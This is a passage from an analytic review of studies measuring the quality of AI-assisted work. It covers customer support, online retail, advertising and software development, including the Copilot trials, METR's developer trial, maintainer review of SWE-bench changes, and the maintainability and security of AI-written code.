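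Other support studies judge quality by customers' tone, complaints, and requests for a human agent. Zhang and Narayandas (2026) found that suggested replies made agents faster and customers' messages more positive in tone, but that the tool did poorly when the customer was already complaining about an earlier failure. They call their study a randomized field experiment. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company selected agents for access on many different dates, and the researchers tested whether the timing was related to the agents' characteristics. Such a test can reveal a pattern only in recorded characteristics. For telephone support, Wang and colleagues cite a separate 2023 study, Wang et al., in which voice-based AI reduced complaints in some cases, but more callers asked for a human agent when it misunderstood them.

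### Returns and reviews in online retail

Online shops can follow a customer for longer than a support desk usually does. If a chatbot says a coat is waterproof and it isn't, the buyer may return it or give it a bad review. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomized experiments at a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. To check quality, they tracked returns over the year after purchase and the share of reviews with four or five stars.

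A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16%. AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%, and AI help with interpreting searches raised them by 3%. Returns and reviews did not get significantly worse in any of these experiments. Returns fell by 4% with the product descriptions, which would make sense if the descriptions gave buyers a more accurate idea of the product.

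These results suggest that the chatbot didn't grossly deceive customers, but they could miss many smaller errors. A buyer may keep a disappointing item because it was cheap, and a customer who doesn't buy because of a wrong answer has nothing to return. Fang and colleagues could not check the chatbot's answers because the platform withheld its conversations to protect privacy. The control group in that experiment got only an automatic message that no help was available. The returns and reviews therefore show how customers fared with a chatbot compared with no help, but not whether its answers were as good as a person's.

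Returns and reviews also exist only for people who bought something. The chatbot raised the purchase rate by 22%, so the buyers in the two groups may have differed even though the original groups were alike. If the chatbot mainly persuaded hesitant customers, they might have returned more products regardless of what it told them.

One result looks too good. Returns fell by 11% among buyers in the group assigned to AI-written notifications on their phones, but only about 40% of that group received such messages. If the messages caused the whole fall, they must have cut returns by more than a quarter among the buyers who received them, which seems a lot for a change of wording. (One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two others were consultants to it.)

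### Do people's ratings predict clicks?

In advertising, researchers can compare what readers think of the work with how well it performs. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 people online to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another participant or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. The pairs had 40 minutes to produce as many ads as they could, and made 11,024 in all. Nobody worked alone, and human pairs could also generate images with AI. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI agent.

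People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per person than the other group. A separate sample of about 1,200 people rated the ads from 1 to 7, with at least three ratings for each ad. They rated the AI group's text 0.33 points higher and its images 0.13 points lower, and said they were about equally likely to click on either group's ads.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks, a click rate of about 0.15%. Each additional point for text was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher and about 4% more time spent on the report, although the result for time narrowly missed statistical significance. Ads cost $0.29 (2.5%) less per click for each additional point for the image.

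These relationships are small. AI's advantage of 0.33 points in text would bring about two extra clicks per 100,000 appearances (0.33 × 0.007 percentage points), on top of roughly 150. Its disadvantage in images would add about four cents to the cost of a click. After adjustment for the ratings, the two groups' click rates were almost identical, and the confidence interval for the difference extended roughly 5% of the average click rate in either direction. A panel that saw only the text would have reported a clear gain from AI, but AI made almost no difference to how the ads performed on X.

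The raters' statements about whether they would click did not predict clicks or costs when the analysis also included the text and image ratings, though they might have done so by themselves. The true relationships may be stronger than the estimates, because averages of three or four ratings are noisy, and noise in a predictor makes its effect look smaller. The platform's software also influences who sees each ad, and Ju and Aral could only partly adjust for that.

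Clicks are a flawed measure of quality, because an ad that misdescribes the report could attract more of them than an accurate one. Reading time helps detect this, since a misled reader will probably leave quickly. The ads people made with AI also resembled each other more. Neither measure captures this similarity, and a rater who judges one ad at a time can't see it, but it may matter to an organisation that wants to test many different approaches.

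Fang and colleagues' experiment with product titles for Google ads shows another way readers' ratings can mislead. Titles rewritten by AI got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' originals. Sales were also 4.5% lower, although that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers think the AI left out keywords that shoppers search for. A panel of ordinary readers might well have preferred the new titles, since a string of search terms is unpleasant to read.

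## Software: tests, code review and acceptance by maintainers

Programmers can run their code before anyone relies on it, whereas a support agent may never learn that she gave a customer a wrong answer. Most software teams also have a second person read each change. Researchers can use the results of these checks without hiring their own graders, but each check misses some kinds of error.

### From a draft to an accepted change

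Suppose a programmer at an online shop writes code to take 10% off orders above $100. She first builds the program, which means using software to translate her code into a form the computer can run. The build fails if she has left out a bracket, but not if she has typed 100% instead of 10%, because a 100% discount is also valid code.

Automated tests are short programs that run the code on chosen examples and compare the results with the right answers. A test that checks whether a $120 order costs $108 will catch a bug that takes off 100% instead of 10%. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. If nobody has written a test with a gift card, the code may pass every test and still wrongly sell a $150 gift card for $135.

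She then opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the change. The colleague may remember the gift cards. He may also notice that the shop already has code for discounts, so the new code will be hard to keep consistent with the old, a problem no test would reveal. He can ask her to revise the change, sometimes more than once. But he may be busy, skim it and approve it. After approval, somebody merges the change into the shop's software. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, maintainers decide which changes to merge.

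A merge shows that a change satisfied whoever looked at it. It is a better sign of quality than a passed test if the reviewer was careful, but it adds very little if nobody read the code. Some mistakes become apparent only months later.

### The first Copilot experiment

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through a freelancing website in May and June 2022, shortly before Copilot's general release, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to it. All the programmers had to write a toy web server, a program that receives a request for a file and returns the file or an error message. The researchers supplied twelve tests, which the programmers could see but not change, and timed each programmer until their program first passed all twelve. Pay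 ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −11 to +25 points, so the study could not rule out a considerable drop.

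The speed comparison included only programs that had passed the same tests, so handing in a failing program could not make a group look faster. The comparison did not show whether one group's programs were better in other ways. For example, the server was supposed to return files from one folder, but the instructions did not mention requests for files outside that folder, which are a common way of stealing private data. A program that allowed such requests would have passed unless one of the twelve tests included such a request, and the pay scale gave programmers no reason to spend time preventing them.

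Peng and colleagues say plainly that they did not examine code quality. They add that Copilot could raise it by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or lower it if she pays less attention. (Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.)

### Three companies and 4,867 developers

A small exercise with visible tests is very different from ordinary programming. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed field experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group of developers access to Copilot some months before the rest. The manufacturer gave everyone access in random order within about six weeks.

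The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised this number by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Of the three separate estimates, only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

The 26% is an estimate for developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. The offer itself had a much smaller effect, partly because fewer than half of the developers at Microsoft tried Copilot in the first 29 weeks. Cui and colleagues estimate that the offer raised completed pull requests by about 5% in the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, with an interval from −2% to +12%. They also report an earlier experiment that Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a fall of 39%, with a standard error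 of 37 points. Including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The researchers had no access to the code, so they judged its quality from records of the checks run on it. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by about nine percentage points from near 51%, a 17% drop. But developers also built their programs 92% more often. They may have accepted a suggestion, built the program to see whether it worked, and tried again if it didn't. Together, the two changes mean roughly 59% more successful builds (1.92 × 0.83). A failed build also stops a programmer before she submits anything, so the lower success rate is a sign of more trial and error and only weak evidence of worse finished work.

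Microsoft had better measures because its records included what happened in code review. The company requires every change to pass automated checks and get approval from at least one colleague before it is merged.

| Measure at Microsoft | Average | Change with Copilot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a pull request's reviewers who approved it | 60% | +10% | +3% to +16% |
| Pull requests with at least one approval | 37% | +7% | −1% to +15% |
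| Comments per pull request | 0.92 | +23% | −32% to +78% |
| Clashes with other people's changes, per pull request | 0.02 | +8% | −91% to +106% |
| Clashes per file changed | 0.01 | −10% | −56% to +37% |
| Hours from submission to merge | 21.8 | −7% | −57% to +43% |

The changes are percentages of the averages, so the first row shows a rise of about six percentage points. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that quality fell at Microsoft, and the higher approval rate is mildly encouraging. But the last four intervals are so wide that they rule out very little. If reviewers had written three quarters more comments on work done with Copilot, the study might not have detected it.

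The approval rate could rise without any improvement in the work. If Copilot led developers to split the same work into smaller pull requests, they would submit more of them, and reviewers would probably approve a larger share because small changes are easier to read. Cui and colleagues reply that company habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a period when a new tool was changing how people wrote code. The reviewers also worked with the developers and may have known who had Copilot.

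The first two rows of the table also look inconsistent, since an average of 60% of reviewers approved but only 37% of pull requests had any approval. Both can be true only if the first figure leaves out many pull requests, presumably those without a recorded reviewer. The significant result would then apply only to pull requests that somebody reviewed.

The data from Accenture contain no approval rates, which would have been even more useful. Its developers change their clients' live software, where mistakes are more serious, and Cui and colleagues report that every pull request there goes through several stages of review.

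### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR avoided the problem of counting pull requests by fixing the tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be available. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

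Developers listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they most often used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their work for review as usual, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the time they spent before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour and collected screen recordings to check, among other things, whether they followed the rules.

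The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others after adjustment for the forecasts. METR's confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39%. Lijo recalculated it with a method suited to a sample of 16 people and got −0.2% to 41.6%. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore weaker than the original interval suggests.

Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. A survey of the same developers would therefore have reported a large time saving, even though their measured times were longer with AI.

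Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other programmers. These developers knew their projects so well that a tool without that knowledge had little to add. The AI models in the study are also old by now. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers were 18% to 25% faster with AI, depending on the calculation, though METR warned of selection effects in which developers and tasks entered the study.

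### What the trial recorded about the code

The trial's best protection against low quality was its definition of finished work. If a developer saved an hour by submitting a careless AI draft and the reviewer sent it back, the time she spent repairing it counted towards her total. The 19% therefore estimates the extra time needed to produce work that satisfied the project. In the writing experiments, timing ended when people handed in the text, and they did not have to correct it afterwards.

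Time spent on repairs after review is also the trial's closest measure of the quality of the first submissions. Lijo's figures, which come from the developers' own reports, are 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 minutes without, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because repair time depends on the reviewer as well as on the code. A fault adds no repair time if the reviewer misses it. Becker and colleagues note that some people in open-source software review in depth, while others merge changes without any review. A developer may also spend longer after review because the reviewer suggested a worthwhile addition. Some tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers assigned them the average repair time for their group. Under extreme assumptions about the missing times, the slowdown stayed between 14% and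 23%.

The researchers thought the pull requests with AI looked about as good as those without it, and every developer reported submitting only high-quality work. Neither judgment came from blind grading, and the developers had also just misjudged how AI affected their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with their opinions of their own code.

There is evidence that the developers in METR's trial checked what the AI gave them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. All of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. By comparison, most of the ChatGPT users in Noy and Zhang's experiment handed in its text with few or no changes. Quality may have held up in METR's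 trial because experienced developers with a reputation in their projects checked and corrected the AI's code. If so, it might not hold up among people who skip that work.

Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI. This difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.16), and extra lines can be useful tests as well as padding. If the increase is real, though, there will be more code to maintain, and reviewers might not object to it.

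### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

METR next examined code that AI systems had written without a developer's help. Such code is often graded with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. The AI system receives a report and the project's code and writes a change. An automated grader counts the problem as solved if the change passes a set of tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR compared the grader's results with the judgments of project maintainers.

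METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Those three projects account for 95 of its 500 problems. The maintainers judged 296 changes by five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, and used the other 31 to check that assumption. Those 31 changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of the problems.

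The maintainers reviewed the changes in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They never saw two attempts at the same problem in one batch. METR had removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to changes without new tests, which favoured the AI. For each change, the maintainers either accepted it or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

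METR also mixed in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. People disagree about code, and standards shift, so even an AI that reproduced the human developers' code exactly would be unlikely to score 100%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if 58% of a model's changes pass the tests and the maintainers accept 23%, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 34%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. METR's average gaps were close to these, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

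By the same figures, the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests (23 / 58), compared with 68% of the human changes. An automated score alone would have made the AI's work look much closer to usable than the maintainers thought it was.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes by chance or taste but never accept a bad one. Under that assumption, 59% of the AI changes that passed the tests were good enough to merge (40 / 68). If maintainers also accept 10% of bad changes, the share falls to about 52%, so the adjustment may make the AI's changes look better than they are. The 68% acceptance rate for good changes is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes. If the true rate were 55%, the gap in the example would be 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be 30 points. METR's margin of error for the gap does not include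 this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but did not solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A user would notice the first two kinds of fault, while the third mainly affects the next programmer to work on the code. METR therefore repeated the comparison with a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still only about half as high as with the automated grader.

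METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The AI had one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again, and the 47 human changes had already been through that process. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some human changes from years of working on the code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Weak evidence suggested that the gap was widening with newer models, but this depended on which models METR included.

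The study also graded drafts that no developer had edited. It shows how much work automated tests can leave for a person, but not how many faults would remain once that work was done.

### Evidence from 2026

These experiments used tools from 2022 to 2025, and programmers now give AI much larger jobs. The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from companies' records. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. By May 2026 its data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

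This evidence is observational and comes from a firm with a product to sell, and the three measures are not equally informative. Bugs per developer will rise if each developer produces more code of the same quality. Incidents per pull request avoid that problem but could still rise if pull requests have become larger. Longer reviews might mean that AI-written changes need more care, or that they wait longer because reviewers have too many of them.

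Engineers at Google and Stripe now accept a great deal of AI-written code. *Vibe Coding* cites a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Stripe, a payments company, merges over 1,300 pull requests each week written entirely by AI agents. These figures would be better evidence of quality if the companies also published how many changes reviewers rejected and how long each review took. A reviewer who has to approve three times as many changes a day may accept code that she would once have sent back.

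### How often studies measure code quality

Most research on AI coding tools pays more attention to speed. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies and counted 418 uses of a measure. Time accounted for 84 of them and code quality for 43, or about 10%. The 43 include developers' opinions, such as how readable they found the code, as well as objective measures such as how much of it the tests cover. (Success at a task is a separate category, so the review's count for code quality does not include every check of whether a program worked.)

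The review counts measures and doesn't give the share of studies that looked at code quality. The 27 studies that were explicitly about productivity contain 16 code-quality results that Wittig and colleagues could classify as better, worse, mixed or unchanged. Those results came from at most 16 studies, so at least 11 of the 27 had no such result.

Only three of the 16 results were negative. Two came from studies that found more bugs and other reported problems, and one from a study where pull requests needed more revisions. But many of the others were neutral, and Wittig and colleagues counted statistical results as neutral when they were not significant, so a neutral result does not show that quality held up.

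Across all outcomes in the 27 studies, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

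## Software after it is merged: maintainability, defects and security

Suppose the online shop's reviewer approves the new discount code without noticing that the shop already has code for discounts. At first, customers pay the right prices and every test passes. Eight months later, a programmer who didn't write the duplicate has to change how the shop rounds discounted prices. She updates one copy of the code and misses the other, so some customers pay the wrong amount.

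Code is maintainable if other people can understand and change it without much effort or risk. Its author is a poor judge of this because she remembers what every part is for. Security flaws can also go unnoticed until an attacker finds them.

Most experiments end before either kind of problem can appear. Timing stops when the programmer's tests pass or, in METR's trial, when the change has been through review. Companies also tend to give the control group the tool after a few months, as Microsoft and Accenture did with Copilot, which leaves no group without AI for comparison. Researchers with access to the code could still track what was written before then, because a project's history records who wrote each line and when.

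### A second developer takes over

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured maintainability by having one developer extend another's work. In late 2024 and early 2025, they collected solutions from 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. All the volunteers worked on a small recipe website that the researchers had deliberately built with some poor code.

In the first stage, developers added a filter for total cooking time and fixed a bug. They handed in 39 working solutions written with AI (mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor) and 37 written without it. In the second stage, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving. They worked without AI and did not know who had written the code. Forty of them extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended code written without AI.

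| Second-stage measure | AI-assisted code | Other code | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Share of code the tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

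CodeHealth is a commercial score that falls with each "code smell", a pattern that tends to make code hard to change, such as deeply nested conditions.

None of the differences is significant, but the estimate for time is imprecise. An extra 38 minutes would be 22% more than the median for the other code, so a manager who would tolerate a 10% slowdown could not conclude that maintainability held up. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second stage but got 75. With that sample, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.66 SD but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2 SD, and they treat the result as evidence against large effects only. The times were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates, and some participants spent hours learning Java or setting up their computers.

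The CodeHealth score is an average over all of the roughly 50 files in the application, and the typical second-stage developer changed four of them. Even clumsy code in those four would hardly have changed the score, so its interval is weak evidence that quality held up, even though it looks much more reassuring.

Borg and colleagues randomly assigned code to the developers who extended it, but they did not randomly assign who wrote it with AI. Developers who preferred AI used it, and fewer of them were advanced Java programmers. The trial therefore compares code from people who like working with AI to code from people who mostly don't, and developers whose employers make them use AI might produce worse code. After adjusting for Java skill, the researchers estimated that code by habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with a range from 45% less to 33% more.

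The task may also have been too small to expose the problems that slow down real teams. The whole website had about 2,000 lines of code, and one second-stage developer said the change took fewer than ten. Sheer volume is a greater worry in larger systems. The median AI user in the first stage added fewer lines than the median developer without AI (123 compared with 166), but four AI users added more than 2,000 each, and one of those added 10,788. (Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score.)

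### When an AI agent makes the next change

The second developer is now often an AI agent, a case that Borg and colleagues did not study. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used agents for both stages. They took 1,377 problems from public programming benchmarks, removed the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the tests of existing behaviour. The same AI model then tried to solve the original problem twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human one.

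In 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, the model solved fewer problems when it started from agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It solved more in three and the same number in one. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better.

This is evidence that two versions can pass the same tests and still differ in how easy they are to build on. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the problems and their tests came from projects built on the human version, and the models may have seen that version in training. The agents' code was also a draft that no developer had edited. On *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a set of 21 tests of whether agents' changes keep a program maintainable, the best system solved 57.1% of cases and the average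 system 36.2%.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Large systems and longer periods are easier to study through records. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Projects can store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and the researchers used the date this file first appeared as the adoption date. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

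To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated how likely each candidate was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and its history of activity, such as pull requests and active users. They included monthly figures for the previous six months because a growing project and a shrinking one can look alike on a single date. They then matched each adopter with three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar estimated likelihood of doing so and the same main programming language. Some projects matched several adopters, which left 1,380 in the comparison group.

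The researchers used these projects and the adopters' records from before adoption to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted figures. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
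| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |

Static analysis software reads code without running it and flags suspicious or awkward passages. The complexity score rises with the number of branches and nested conditions a reader has to follow.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted. That gain had disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed higher.

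Both of these are totals for the whole project, so they rise when it grows. If a project has 10,000 lines and 100 warnings, adding 3,000 lines of the same quality will bring it to 130 warnings, a 30% increase. He and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounted for each project's changing size, and found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings (−1%, with an interval from −7% to +6%). Complexity was still 9% higher. That figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the second analysis also held the previous month's complexity constant. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Cursor made code more complex, but not that it led to more warnings per line.

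He and colleagues suggest that the accumulated problems slowed later work. But they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out the gain in speed. They think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

Matching projects on past activity doesn't account for a team's plans. If a team installed Cursor because it had decided to rebuild its product, its code would have grown quickly and become more complex even without the tool. The burst of output in the first month could reflect such plans as easily as an effect of Cursor. The adopters and the comparison group had developed similarly before adoption, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would have continued to do so. The effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects where the people who set up Cursor made at least 80% of the commits. This also points to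 Cursor as the cause, unless those teams had the biggest plans.

The comparison group also included some AI use, because developers can use ChatGPT without leaving any trace in a project. Among the adopters, 382 showed signs of other AI tools. The median adopter had only three contributors, so the results may not apply to a company where several people check every change.

### Later bug fixes

None of He and colleagues' measures shows whether the software failed more often. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* by counting later bug fixes. They selected 508 files created by AI agents and 508 created by people, from the same 100 open-source projects and the same period, and followed them for at least six months. They used software to classify each later change by its purpose.

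Bug fixes made up 181 of the 1,543 changes to the agents' files and 284 of the 1,695 changes to the human files. The agents' files had about 0.36 fixes each, roughly a third fewer than the 0.56 per human file.

This study is observational, so developers may have given agents the simpler files. Sawada and colleagues warn that people may also avoid changing AI-written code because they find it hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly be used. A bug in a file nobody uses will never need fixing. The human files may also include AI-assisted work, because the researchers identified agents by account name, and a developer who pastes in chatbot code commits it under her own name.

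### Do people write less secure code with AI?

Working code can still be insecure, and ordinary tests seldom reveal the problem. Early experiments on whether AI makes code less secure had mixed results. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 58 students in which AI increased critical security bugs by at most 10%, and another with 25 participants in which it improved security on the more complex problems.

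The tools were also changing. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure AI suggestions fell from 37% to 27%. Both figures are for suggestions, which a careful programmer may reject or repair.

In their own experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tested finished programs by 44 professional developers. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI, in random order. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to write the part of a program that gets a user's permission to read her Gmail inbox. The developers knew that security would count.

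With Copilot, 20 of 22 Gmail programs worked, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Everyone completed the encryption task, taking 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. But no program in either group was fully secure. For example, none of the encryption programs checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another website could have intercepted the connection.

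Copilot had no significant effect on security, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. A mistake that every developer makes without AI can't become more common with it, and the less frequent mistakes were too rare to compare. For example, two developers without Copilot and one with it wrote programs that accepted any certificate.

Copilot can increase harm even if the rate of flaws stays the same, because attackers can exploit only programs that work. It doubled the number of working Gmail programs that were insecure. Most of the developers would probably have released these programs, since only two of the 22 with Copilot and five of the 22 without it said their Gmail program was insecure.

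Two researchers independently inspected every program and almost always agreed. Mousavi and colleagues don't report hiding from them which programs involved Copilot. They also returned to the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review its code for security. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing name checks, but it did not properly fix the flaws in the Gmail programs. Only two developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot themselves. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer tools may well make fewer of these mistakes.

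### Which measures are closest to harm

In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and declines in correctness, security and maintainability. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Passages that may cause trouble | Totals rise with the amount of code, and many warnings are harmless |
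| Time to modify | What the next developer has to spend | People differ greatly in speed, and short tasks may miss design problems |
| Bug reports and fixes | Faults that somebody noticed | Heavily used code reveals more of its faults |
| Reverted changes | Changes that the team decided to undo | Reverts are rare, and plans may simply have changed |
| Security flaws found by inspection | Openings for an attacker | Nobody may ever exploit them |
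| Incidents, such as outages and stolen data | Harm to users | They are rare and hard to trace to one change |

Warnings are the least direct measure of harm. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined AI-written changes in real projects and found that 89.3% of the problems AI introduced were code smells, 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% concerned security. A 30% rise in warnings could therefore consist entirely of code smells that no user would notice, or it could include a few serious flaws. Researchers should at least report the three kinds separately.

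Time to modify is a much better measure of maintainability, because lost hours matter in themselves. It also accounts for the volume of code, since extra code counts only if it slows somebody down. Reverts are strong evidence about individual changes, but they made up less than 1% of the changes Sawada and colleagues classified, so only a very large study could compare revert rates. Incidents are the measure closest to harm, so the rise in incidents in Faros AI's figures is worth investigating in a randomized study.

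Counting bugs per finished task is better than counting them per line of code, because longer code can hide an increase in bugs. Suppose a feature takes 100 lines by hand and contains two bugs, while the AI-assisted version takes 200 lines and contains three. Bugs per hundred lines fall from 2 to 1.5, yet users of the feature encounter more bugs. A company that randomly allows AI on some tasks, as METR did, could label the resulting changes and check a year later how many had needed a bug fix or caused an incident. It would need no extra graders, because its own records would already contain most of the data.

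## How often people catch the mistakes in AI output

Software usually goes through tests and a colleague's review before anyone relies on it, but the only check on an AI-drafted letter or report may be the worker who reads it before sending. The number of errors left in the final version then depends on how many the draft contained and what share the worker caught. Experiments that grade the final version measure only the combined result, so a clean report may mean that the worker checked it well or that the draft had no errors. To measure the checking separately, researchers need to know which errors were in the draft.

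### Seeded errors and false alarms

To measure how often people catch mistakes, researchers usually take drafts they have verified, add a known mistake, such as a wrong price, to some of them, and ask people to review the whole set. The detection rate is the share of these added mistakes that reviewers find. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that reviewers flag as wrong.

A study needs to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Imagine that two editors at a travel company each review 40 AI-written hotel descriptions, half of which contain a seeded error. Ruth flags 16 of the flawed descriptions and 10 of the sound ones. Omar flags 12 of the flawed descriptions and one sound one. Ruth detects 80% of the errors and Omar 60%, but her false-alarm rate is 50% and his is 5%. If 20 of every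 1,000 descriptions in ordinary work contained an error, Ruth would flag 16 of them along with 490 sound descriptions, and Omar would flag 12 along with 49. The company would probably prefer Omar unless a missed error could hurt somebody.

The best designs use pairs of documents that differ only in the error, as Fox and colleagues did for language-model graders. Each human reviewer should see only one version, since anyone who saw both could spot what had changed.

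Researchers also have to decide what counts as catching an error. A physician editing an AI-drafted message to a patient might delete a wrong sentence because she dislikes its tone, or notice a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong dose. The only thing that matters to the patient is whether the final message is correct.

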